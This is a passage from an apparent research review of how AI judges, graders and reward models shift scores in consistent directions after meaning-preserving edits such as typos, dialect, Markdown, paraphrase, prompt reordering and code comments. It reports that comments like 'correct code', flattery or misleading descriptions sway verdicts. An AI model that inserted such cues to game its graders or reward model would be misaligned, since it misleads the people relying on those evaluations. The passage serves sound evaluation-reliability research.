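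In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant. Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics (p = 0.017). If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the twelve would have a p-value this low about one time in five. The models could apparently recognise a correct solution however the student phrased it, but they gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, which can hide a small penalty.

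Under the prompt's instructions, the essay penalties are errors if the essays' content stayed the same. This is easy to check in algebra, since x = 4 is the same answer when the explanation around it is in slang. It is harder to check in an argumentative essay, because the content includes how precisely the essay states a claim and how one point leads to the next. Turning formal prose into slang can make both less clear. Jadhav and colleagues set one content score per question themselves, and no independent grader checked whether the rewritten essays deserved the same mark as the originals.

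The case for calling the penalty an error is therefore strongest for grammar mistakes, which leave most of the argument untouched. These mistakes lowered scores by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The 1.9-point deduction for informal language probably combines an unwarranted style penalty with a fair response to a weaker essay, in unknown proportions. If people marked the original and rewritten essays blind, with the same instruction to ignore style, their scores would help separate the two.

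*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports a much more robust grader. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test they studied. Students taking the test say how they would handle a difficult situation at work or in a team. The rubric rewards behaviour such as suggesting ways to resolve a conflict and gives no credit for writing quality. GPT-5-series models pick out relevant features of the answer, and a simpler statistical model, trained on human ratings, converts those features into a score from 1 to 5.

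The researchers damaged 545 answers by inserting, deleting or replacing random characters. The average score was 3.11 on the original answers, 3.06 with 5% of characters edited and 3.21 with 10%, so small amounts of damage did not shift scores in a consistent direction. The average was still 2.98 at 30%, where a person can barely read the text, but then fell quickly to 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%. Low scores at those levels are no longer errors, because much of the content is gone.

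Simpler English lowered the scores slightly. When a language model rewrote the answers at about a third-grade reading level, the average fell to 2.89, while a version at about a thirteenth-grade level averaged 3.22. The simplest versions were also about a fifth shorter, so the rewriting may have removed some content along with the long words.

This grader uses newer models and checks for specific behaviour instead of judging overall quality. These differences could explain why it ignored errors that the essay graders marked down. Neither study varies the model and the rubric separately, so they cannot show which difference matters more.

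### Non-standard English in real essays

The grading experiment used invented answers, but *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used 12,100 real essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The writers had 11 different first languages among them, and trained human raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Gayed scored the essays with a version of Gemma-3-27B trained further on human-scored essays. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones.

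This pattern could reflect a penalty for particular kinds of non-native English, or it could reflect differences in essay quality within the medium band. The public data include only the band that human raters assigned, not the exact score, and the medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5. Among German speakers, 61% of essays reached the high band, compared with 17% among Japanese speakers. The German essays in the medium band may well have been better on average than the Japanese ones, in which case a fair grader would also score them higher. Because this observational study compares different essays, it cannot isolate the effect of wording as a comparison between two versions of the same essay can.

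Dialect can also affect how a model judges the writer. Ryu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Hofmann and colleagues, in which language models judged speakers of African American English far more negatively than speakers of Standard American English when the texts had the same content. FABLE's colloquial condition cannot test for this because it adds particles to sentences but keeps standard grammar.

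### Typos and stray spaces in patient messages

Models that give medical advice also turn a text into a verdict, though they are not AI judges in the usual sense. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of change to 61 synthetic cancer cases with patient questions and 147 health questions from Reddit. One added or replaced letters at 3% of positions, and another inserted spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Four models, including GPT-4, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B, then wrote advice. Llama-3-8B also read all the advice and extracted whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

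The models' advice varied even on identical messages, so the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they simply asked again. The remaining increases, in percentage points, were:

| Change to the message | Self-management advice changed, either way | Self-management advice changed towards less care | Visit advice changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.90 |
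| Extra whitespace | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.95 |
| All lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 3.85 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage for all nine kinds of input change. In the paper, figures of about that size are the rates at which advice changed in either direction. For typos, changes towards self-management increased by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

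Even the significant figures don't show the net shift, because the paper has no matching column for changes towards more care. If all the rates are shares of the same set of cases, as the definitions suggest, those changes can be calculated by subtraction. About six of the seven extra points under typos would then be changes away from self-management. Extra whitespace seems to have caused a net shift towards less care instead in advice about visits, since changes towards fewer visits rose by 3.95 points while changes of any kind rose by only 0.94.

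Gourabathina and colleagues interpret the results as general brittleness "rather than consistent or directional effects of specific perturbations". *Sense and Sensitivity*, a follow-up by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), supports that caution. It compared five models with physicians and found that the models recommended unnecessary care more often, especially after changes to the patient's gender or tone. The follow-up did not test typos, and it used different models and a larger set of cases, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Together, though, they show that untidy or emotional messages do not always lead to less care.

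To control for changes in meaning, the researchers in the follow-up also repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. The physicians' average accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points in these cases, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. The rewrites therefore lowered the models' accuracy without altering the physicians' decision, although a yes-or-no decision can stay the same when a rewrite changes some clinical detail.

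### Newer and stronger judges

FABLE's newest judge, Gemma-4-12B, was released in June 2026, and GPT-5.4 in March. No published audit appears to have repeated the typo test on judges released later that year. The nearest evidence concerns other irrelevant changes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges on 419 pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, but only 12% to 15% from the more accurate MiniMax models. Their measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. More accurate judges were less biased, but all of them showed some bias.

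FABLE fits this pattern only roughly. Under typos at 30%, Gemma-4-12B changed 1.2% of its verdicts, fewer than GPT-5.4 with 1.7%, although its changes were less balanced. The large shift occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and can't be assumed to occur in a current frontier model. GPT-5.4 was close to balanced on this task, with a net shift of six verdicts in 3,822. Small open models remain attractive as judges because they are cheap to run on large amounts of text, but their risk of a directional shift is well documented.

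## Shifts caused by paraphrase, formatting and code style

Rewording a text or changing its layout can change the score an AI judge gives it, even when the text has no typos. Researchers have tested this with paraphrases, answer formats, code comments and changes to the judge's instructions. Many of these studies report only how often verdicts changed or how far accuracy fell, so telling a directional shift from noise takes some extra work.

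### Twenty-eight rewrites of one benchmark

Wu and colleagues started from RewardBench, a set of questions that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it ranks the better answer first. The researchers applied 28 transformations to these pairs and tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven score each answer separately, and the other three are language models that choose between two answers.

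Nine of the 28 transformations follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Ten imitate natural variation, including paraphrases, typos and repeated translation into Spanish and back. The remaining nine target code, mathematics or safety questions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the ten models for seven of the transformations.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Models below 50% |
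|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around question and answers | 71–95% | 74–95% | 0 |
| Keyboard typos | 75–92% | 66–90% | 0 |
| Code shortened automatically, same function | 70–99% | 62–96% | 0 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 55–98% | 53–95% | 0 |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 70–99% | 60–99% | 0 |
| "# bad" in the better program, "# good" in the worse | 70–99% | 10–63% | 8 |
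| Each program followed by the other one | 70–99% | 13–81% | 7 |

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer always gives the result inside a "boxed" typesetting command, and the wrong answer always gives it under the heading "# Answer". For the format swap, Wu and colleagues exchanged the two formats without changing the mathematics. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on average across the ten models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, from above 95% to 73%, while InternLM2-20B gained a point.

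Paraphrasing often lowered scores more than typos did. The same Skywork model lost 16 points from paraphrasing and 4 from keyboard typos, although InternLM2-20B lost nearly the same amount from each, 8 and 7 points. These figures don't show the direction of any shift, because the researchers paraphrased the question and both answers. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. The paraphrasing model may also have given both answers the same style, removing a stylistic clue that had marked the better one.

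### Why accuracy below 50% points to a consistent error

The formula for random flips between pass and fail also applies to accuracy. If a reward model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly and a surface change flips each verdict with probability k, the new accuracy is

½ + (a − ½)(1 − 2k)

If a is above one half, the result can fall below one half only if k is also above one half. Purely random verdicts correspond to k = ½ and give exactly 50%. One model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, went from 96% to 10% when the better program carried the "# bad" comments. For the formula to give 10%, k would have to be about 0.93, and a change that reverses 93% of verdicts is not noise in any useful sense.

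Noise in the scores themselves leads to almost the same limit. If the better answer starts with a higher score and the change adds symmetric random error to the gap, the better answer still has at least an even chance of staying ahead. Expected accuracy therefore cannot fall below a/2, which is 48% for this model. It would fall that far only if the better answer had a tiny lead in every pair the model ranked correctly and a huge deficit in the others. Accuracy on a small sample could be somewhat lower by chance, but not as low as 10%.

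The other comment test, which works as a control, put "# bad" on both programs, and nine of the ten models stayed at or above 88%. The comment alone did little harm to the ranking because a penalty on both programs largely cancels out. The harm came when one program carried "# bad" and the other carried praise.

Another edit appends each answer's program to the other answer. Both answers then contain the same two programs in opposite orders, but only the first program runs because it ends with a return statement. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B picked the right answer in 15% of these pairs, apparently because it gave more weight to the program that came last.

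When accuracy falls below 50%, the errors must be linked to which answer is better, even if the edit treated both answers the same way. One transformation shifted each letter of the question two places along the alphabet and left both answers unchanged. GRM-Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 92% to 19%. Without a readable question, the model probably relied on general features of the answers, which in this benchmark favoured the worse one.

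If accuracy falls but stays above 50%, the drop could come from a directional shift or from random noise. The format swap took a model from 95% to 73%, but flipping about a quarter of its verdicts at random would have done the same. The raw rewards, which Wu and colleagues compare before and after the edit in an appendix, show that the shift was directional. Rewards fell sharply for correct answers, which had lost the box, and rose for wrong answers, which had gained it.

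The researchers also found that some transformations barely changed accuracy but greatly shifted the rewards. This matters when a developer uses the rewards to train a model and only some answers contain the edit.

For formatting in general, a signed comparison is more informative than a drop in accuracy. *SteerRM* (2026), which studies reward models' response to Markdown (simple codes for headings, bold type and lists), defines the effect as

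Δ(x) = f(x, y_md) − f(x, y_pl)

where f is the reward model's score, x the question, and y_md and y_pl the Markdown and plain versions of one answer. The average of Δ over many questions is the signed mean shift for Markdown.

Accuracy can also reveal the direction of a shift if the test varies which answer has the advantage in style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark with three versions of each answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In its "easy" pairs, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and in its "hard" pairs the reverse is true. A reward model that responds only to content should do equally well on both. One that favours length or Markdown will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones, a pattern that a single average would hide.

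### Comments, names and unused functions in code

A program's correctness depends on what it does when it runs, so code is a good place to test surface changes. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 problems from a beginners' programming contest in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, for 2,000 programs in all. The judges saw the task and the program, but no test results or reference solution. They reasoned in writing and gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

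The researchers changed the programs in six ways. Four added comments, which a computer ignores: the words "correct code", a claim that an expert wrote the program, a claim that a beginner wrote it, or a false description of what the code does. The fifth replaced variable names with strings of 24 random letters. The sixth inserted a working function that the program never calls. Every altered program still compiled. A language model inserted the false descriptions, and the researchers checked by hand that it had left the code intact.

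Half the programs are correct and half are not, so comparing the judge's accuracy on the two halves shows the direction of a shift. A change that only confused the judge would tend to lower its accuracy on both halves, while a change that made it more lenient would raise accuracy on correct programs and lower it on incorrect ones. The shift in the share of programs the judge accepts is the change in accuracy on correct programs minus the change on incorrect programs, divided by two. The table gives this shift for Python in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

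| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment: "correct code" | +9.8 | +10.1 | +17.0 | +29.9 |
| Random variable names | +5.2 | +8.2 | +10.3 | +1.3 |
| Comment: expert author | +1.1 | +2.5 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Unused function | −5.6 | +4.3 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Comment: beginner author | −6.5 | −4.0 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Comment: false task description | −21.8 | −12.0 | −10.2 | −17.0 |

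The "correct code" comment and the false description had clear and opposite effects on all four judges, and the pattern was the same in the other languages. In Java, the false description cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Claiming that an expert wrote the code had surprisingly little effect, even though the templates for this claim included phrases such as "guarantees a correct solution". The effect of a single unused function had no consistent direction across judges.

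The Llama result shows how a higher average accuracy can obscure a directional shift. On unaltered Python, this judge was too strict and accepted only 49% of the correct programs. It also accepted 16.5% of the incorrect ones, for an average accuracy of about 66%. With the comment "correct code" at the top of every program, it accepted 83.3% of the correct programs and 41.9% of the incorrect ones, and its average accuracy rose to about 71%. A study that reported only the average would have counted the comment as an improvement and missed the increase in incorrect programs accepted.

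Larger models were not reliably more robust. The false description changed accuracy more for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o-mini, and more for Llama 70B than for Llama 8B. CodeLlama-34B, a programming model, accepted every correct program and about 98% of the incorrect ones when the "correct code" comment was present.

Moon and colleagues then varied the size of two changes to Python programs, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. Random one-letter names made the judge stricter, but longer random names made it more lenient, and the leniency grew with length. A human reviewer would probably find long meaningless names harder to follow. Larger numbers of unused functions also made the judge more lenient. It accepted 36.5% of incorrect programs with no unused functions, about 50% with four, and about 53% with eight, when the average program was more than five times its original length.

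Long names and unused functions both add text, so the judge may be responding to length, to apparent sophistication, or to both. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these possibilities.

They also asked the judge to write test cases and reason through them before judging, without running the code. This reduced the effect of the false description on acceptance from about −12 points to −3, but the effect of the "correct code" comment only fell from +10 points to +7. Average accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from about 72% to 67%.

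### Layout, paraphrase and length in the RAND harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software from the research organisation RAND for running such tests on any AI judge. The software can add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces or indent lines without changing the words. It can also paraphrase a response, or make it longer or shorter while keeping the same facts. The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, using four benchmarks.

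They conclude that layout changes reduce reliability more than paraphrases do. The student essays of the Persuade benchmark, which the judges scored from 1 to 6, seem to support this. The main measure is the share of essays for which the judge's score matched the expected one, averaged here over the four judges:

| Test | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Unaltered copies, scored again | 37.5% |
| Three layout changes | 35.0%, 52.5%, 40.0% |
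| Paraphrase | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% |

The judges matched the expected score no more often on unaltered copies than on most altered copies. The low figures for layout therefore mainly reflect how rarely these judges matched the score exactly on any version. Each test also used only ten essays. If a judge matches four out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 12% to 74%.

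The size of the errors is some evidence of a layout effect. In the first of the three layout tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the expected score by 1.7 points on average, compared with 0.9 on unaltered copies. The error also grew for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.3 against 0.4) and GPT-4o (1.2 against 0.9), but not for Llama 4 Maverick (1.0 against 1.1).

Neither measure can show the direction of a shift, because a score one point too high counts the same as one a point too low. Dev and colleagues also report the concordance correlation, which falls when a judge's average differs from the expected average, but its formula squares that difference and so removes the sign. The signed mean shift would be easy to calculate from the same data.

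On two other benchmarks, the judges mostly gave yes-or-no verdicts about harmful content. Paraphrased responses matched more often than those with a new layout on HarmBench (72% against 50% to 62%), but less often on FORTRESS (57.5% against 72.5% to 82.5%), an exception that the researchers acknowledge. Dev and colleagues suggest that typos are more likely than changes in meaning to disrupt a judge, but their tests don't support this because the layout changes altered only white space and never misspelled a word.

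### Changing the scoring prompt

A judge's score can also change when the judged text stays the same. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept each question and response fixed and changed the instructions around them. The standard prompt listed descriptions for scores 1 to 5 in ascending order. The variants listed them in descending or random order, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a scored reference answer. The table shows how many scores changed for two of the five judges on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses.

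| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric in descending order | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Rubric in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters A to E | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer with score 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

These flip rates don't show the direction of the changes, and neither does the study's other measure of stability, the mean absolute change. But the signed mean shift can't be larger than the mean absolute change. For GPT-4o with the descending rubric, the absolute change averaged 0.29 points, so the signed shift lies between −0.29 and +0.29. The researchers set the temperature to zero but report no repeated runs of the standard prompt as a control, so some of the changed scores may be ordinary run-to-run variation. In Ayyagari's tests, up to almost 10% of pairs of runs at the same setting differed.

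The conventional prompt isn't necessarily the most accurate. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench rose from 0.567 to 0.584 with the rubric in descending order and to 0.595 with it in random order. Li and colleagues still advise against random order, which lowered the correlation for several other judges. When a prompt change shifts a score, the new score may therefore be either less or more accurate than the old one.

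Reference answers have the clearest directional effect. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, three of the judges (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B) tended to give other responses a similar score. This can shift scores in either direction. For example, a reference with a score of 2 lowers a score that would have been 4 and raises one that would have been 1, so the average falls if most responses in the dataset are good.

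The number attached to the reference may not be the whole cause of the shift. Li and colleagues generated a different answer for each score below 5, so a "score 2" reference also contained a weaker example. Isolating the effect of the number would require showing the same answer with different scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that a deployed system may create a similar situation by accident if it leaves a judge's earlier score in the prompt when asking for a new verdict on a revised text.

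Li and colleagues also found that judges favour certain scores whatever the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 gave 5 to more than half of the responses under the standard prompt, while GPT-4o leaned towards 4. This could come from leniency or from a bias towards the number itself. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test that can separate the two by reversing the scale, so that a low number means a good response, and then converting the results back. On a five-point scale, a judge that favours the number 4 would appear generous under the normal scale but harsh under the reversed one, where a 4 converts to a 2. A lenient judge would appear generous under both. The test also compares the disagreement between scales with the disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, a control that Li and colleagues did not include.

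### Length bias and newer judges

Preference for longer answers is the best-known bias of AI judges, and it seems to have shrunk. Norman and colleagues measured this bias on MT-Bench by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and below 0.005 for 17 of them. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, had the highest correlation.

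They contrast this correlation of 0.01 with research from around 2023 that attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to style and length. The first figure is a correlation and the second is a share of variance. The share of variance that a linear relationship explains is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.01 explains only 0.01% of the variance, while 20% to 40% corresponds to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.63. If the figures were comparable, the bias would have almost disappeared.

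The length bias may not have disappeared completely. Norman and colleagues used one pairwise prompt and one definition of the bias, and they warn against generalising beyond that. They also compared answers that naturally differed in length, rather than lengthening answers themselves. Yang and colleagues tested padded answers and found that the stronger judges had a much smaller bias, but not a negligible one.

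The human votes in MT-Bench make the near-zero correlations more puzzling. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple predictors given only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of those votes. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with the human votes about 79% to 85% of the time, excluding ties. One would expect judges that agree with people this often to share some of their preference for surface features. The relevant features may mostly be something other than length, or the correlation may miss part of the effect.

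Attempts to remove length bias from a benchmark can also create the opposite bias. Chen and colleagues report that RewardBench's rule against preferred answers being longer than rejected ones left the shorter answer correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge biased towards short answers would gain accuracy on such a benchmark.

Reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward on the RewardBench 2 benchmark of 0.27 for a Skywork model and 0.37 for one from the Allen Institute for AI, both with eight billion parameters. Part of this may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more complete. But both correlations are far from zero, so the finding about AI judges should not be carried over to reward models.

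The evidence for the other shifts is older. Wu and colleagues chose their reward models in December 2024, and the newest judges in the code and scoring-prompt studies date from the first half of 2025. Current models may respond much less to a "correct code" comment, but these studies are too old to show whether they do. Among the 2026 models that Norman and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 still had a position bias of 0.083, while Claude Opus 4.6 had almost none (0.004).

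Replacing a judge with a newer version can shift scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judge calls, finds that the newer version may be harsher or more lenient than the old one. A team that has measured a directional shift in one version therefore needs to measure it again after an upgrade.

A judge that hardly responds to surface changes may also respond too little to changes that matter. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. They made small edits, and human annotators decided which ones changed the correct verdict. At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have.

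## Why a meaningless change can have a consistent effect

Many edits that leave a text's meaning unchanged still shift scores in a consistent direction, even though they give a grader no good reason to raise or lower them. Ceiling effects explain only some of these shifts. Four other explanations have some support. A grader may have learned that certain surface features go with good answers. Damage to a text may make one verdict harder to reach than another. A surface cue may push a model's internal state in a stable direction. Or the grader's design may make one kind of error much easier to make than the other.

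### Features that went with good answers

This explanation works only if some surface feature is more common in the answers that annotators preferred, the grader learned to reward that feature, and the edit adds or removes it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such features in 2,500 examples from the Skywork preference data, which many open reward models are trained on. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time; for technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

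Suppose a reward model has nothing but the list to go on. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it fits the annotators' choices best if a list adds

ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64 points

to an answer's score. Now take two answers with lists, one of which has better content and leads by 0.40 points. The formula gives it a 60% chance of winning. If somebody turns the better answer into plain prose, its score drops by 0.64, it trails by 0.24, and its chance of winning falls to 44%. The ranking has reversed although the content is the same.

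A real reward model also responds to content, and lists sometimes do make an answer better. The model is most likely to rely on formatting as a shortcut when quality is harder to detect than formatting. Ranking can also turn a weak tendency into a consistent one. Annotators' 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a lead of only 0.18 points, but that is enough for a reward model to rank the jargon-filled version first whenever the two answers are otherwise equal.

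Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions showed traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

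However, the size of the imbalance in the training data does not predict the size of the error. Lists had a much larger imbalance than jargon, yet the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too. Their choices differed on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs.

Retraining gives stronger evidence than these correlations. The researchers added examples in which the preferred answer beat a rejected answer that now contained the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, though it rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery. Training data can therefore change these preferences, but this does not prove that the original imbalance created them, since retraining could change them even if they had another cause. A cleaner test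 would be to train two reward models from the same starting point, one on the original data and one on data in which the feature is equally common in preferred and rejected answers. If both penalised its removal equally, the penalty would have to come from somewhere else, such as the underlying language model.

The explanation also fits the results from reWordBench, where correct mathematics answers received lower rewards without their boxed result. It is harder to test on AI judges such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because their training data are not public. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that these three models chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

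The imbalance needed for typos to have a consistent effect is plausible but unmeasured. Careful writers probably make fewer spelling mistakes and give better answers. In judgments of social bias, the association could come from dialect instead. Ryu and colleagues cite earlier research in which features of African American English correlated with annotators' toxicity labels, and classifiers flagged such text as offensive up to twice as often. A judge with a similar association might find more bias in any nonstandard text, including text with typos.

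### Influences on human raters

Where does an imbalance in the annotators' choices come from? Some of it reflects real quality, but anything that consistently sways the annotators has the same effect on the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work this out for one possible influence, psychological strain. They suggest that raters who spend long periods with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If p₀ is the usual probability of choosing such an answer, f the share of comparisons made under strain, and δ the change that strain causes, the probability in the collected data is

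p̄ = p₀ + fδ

With p₀ = 0.50, f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the result is 0.53. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the comforting answer ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12 points higher than the other answer. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions only makes the estimate of 0.53 more precise.

Random mistakes by raters, by contrast, weaken a preference but cannot create one where the true split is even. If raters had recorded the wrong choice in 10% of the list comparisons, the 65.5% would have become 62.4%, and the fitted lead would have shrunk from 0.64 to 0.51 points.

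Raters who share an employer and a workload may also shift together. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group. They supply only about as much independent information as 48 unrelated raters. The correlation makes the average less certain but does not change the expected shift of fδ. It also makes agreement between colleagues weak evidence that their labels are right.

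The arithmetic applies to any consistent influence, including an annotator's irritation with typos. The claim about strain is a hypothesis. Most public reports of strain come from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain alters preference labels. The hypothesis would be less likely if raters' choices stayed stable through a work shift and over several months, after allowing for changes in topic, instructions and the models they were comparing.

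### When one verdict needs more of the text

Ryu and colleagues offer a different explanation for their finding that typos led weaker judges to change neutral verdicts to biased ones far more often than the reverse. A judge has to take in a whole passage to decide that it favours nobody, but a single suggestive phrase may be enough to decide that it favours one person. Typos make the passage harder to understand as a whole but leave many phrases readable.

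One response in the benchmark says that there is no information about Debra Reeves's stamina, but that one of the employees was exhausted by noon. If typos obscure the part about having no information, only a name and a remark about exhaustion remain.

The imbalance could be strong. As a toy example, suppose a neutral verdict requires four phrases, and each stays readable with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All four stay readable in about 66% of cases. If a biased verdict requires only one of four such phrases, at least one stays readable in 99.99% of cases.

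The weakest step in the explanation is the assumption that a judge picks a name when it cannot read enough of the response, whereas a cautious reader would choose the neutral label. The prompt may encourage this. It allows a name if the response supports that person even implicitly, but reserves the neutral label for a response that is completely neutral, applies equally to both people or states that there is too little information. An illegible passage fits none of these descriptions well. Adding "or the text is too damaged to tell" to the neutral option would be an easy way to test this. GPT-5.4 leaned slightly towards the neutral label under combined noise, so picking a name is not inevitable.

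Ryu and colleagues point out that the imbalance fades in stronger judges without significantly reversing. This fits their explanation, but also almost any other in which stronger models read damaged text better. They also argue that the number of kinds of damage matters more than the amount. Combined noise at 30% altered fewer words than typos at 70% (47% against 58%) but caused as many new biased verdicts. However, by their other measure, which counts edited characters, the two conditions did about the same damage (0.425 and 0.423), so this comparison does not support the claim.

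The rival explanation is that the judge just matches damaged names to the options without weighing any evidence. The published results contain some evidence for each explanation.

Misspelled words seem to matter more than untidy text in general. Removing all punctuation and capitals altered 26% of words but left the letters in place, and the ratio of new biased verdicts to new neutral ones was 3.1, not far above the 2.0 to 2.6 expected from random relabelling. Typos at 30% altered about the same share of words (27%), but the ratio was 7.5. Name matching would produce this difference because typos damage the names, but so would unequal evidence, because typos also damage the rest of the text.

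Error rates differ by topic, which is evidence against pure name matching. The same 91 pairs of names appear with every question, so a judge that only matched names should err about equally often on every topic. But under combined noise at 30%, neutral verdicts turned into biased ones 10.2% of the time for religion, 4.2% for gender and 3.7% for age. With only six questions per topic, some of the difference could come from the choice of questions, and the responses may also mention the names more often on some topics.

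Neither explanation on its own accounts for Llama-3.1-8B's strong tendency to name the second person. It changed 23.4% of its verdicts for the first person to the second, but only 4.2% in the other direction. Surviving fragments should point to both people about equally often, unless the responses mention the second more. If Llama falls back on the name it already favoured on clean text, that would explain which person it picks, but not why it stops using the neutral label, its most common verdict on clean text. Unequal evidence is still a reasonable explanation for the move away from the neutral label.

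Ryu and colleagues propose replacing the names with neutral labels or swapping which name goes with which option. A more direct test would put typos only in the names, and then only in the rest of the text. If typos outside the names produced most of the shift, name matching could not be the main cause.

### A stable direction inside the judge

A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, which each layer updates. The list at a given layer is the model's hidden state, and one can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a surface cue moves that point in the same direction for many different texts, and later layers convert the movement into a lower score, the cue will have a consistent effect.

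Xu and colleagues tested this in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. Seven AI judges scored 4,500 answers from nine benchmarks, along with versions of those answers with one of seven cues in a favourable or an unfavourable form. The effect size used here, Cohen's d, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Unfavourable cues lowered scores, with effect sizes from −0.35 (GPT-4.1) to −0.65 (Qwen3-14B). The five favourable cues that tended to raise scores had effect sizes of only 0.02 to 0.16.

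The average changes for Llama-3.1-8B, from a starting mean of 5.84 out of 10, show how much the cues differ:

| Cue | Favourable form | Unfavourable form |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers' opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations added, or marked as missing | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Slightly longer or shorter wording | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Note that the answer was revised, or never reviewed | +0.77 | −0.57 |
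| Attribution to GPT-4 or GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Scholarly or emotional tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

A note that most reviewers approved of the answer lowered its score by almost half a point. This suggests that Llama penalises the presence of a reviewers' note as well as responding to its content. A neutral note, such as "this response has been reviewed", would separate the two effects, but the study did not include one. Human raters compared 250 pairs for each of four cues and rated the two versions as practically equal, so the penalties do not simply reflect a drop in quality that people would notice.

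The researchers then examined the hidden states of three open judges, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the state just before the judge produced its score and subtracted the state for the original answer from the state for the altered one. These differences fell mostly along a few directions, whereas they would have been scattered if the cue had no consistent internal effect. In the 25th of Llama's 32 layers, five directions accounted for 83% to 89% of the variation for each cue they analysed, and a single direction accounted for 39% to 47%. The "direction" for a cue is therefore the main one of several.

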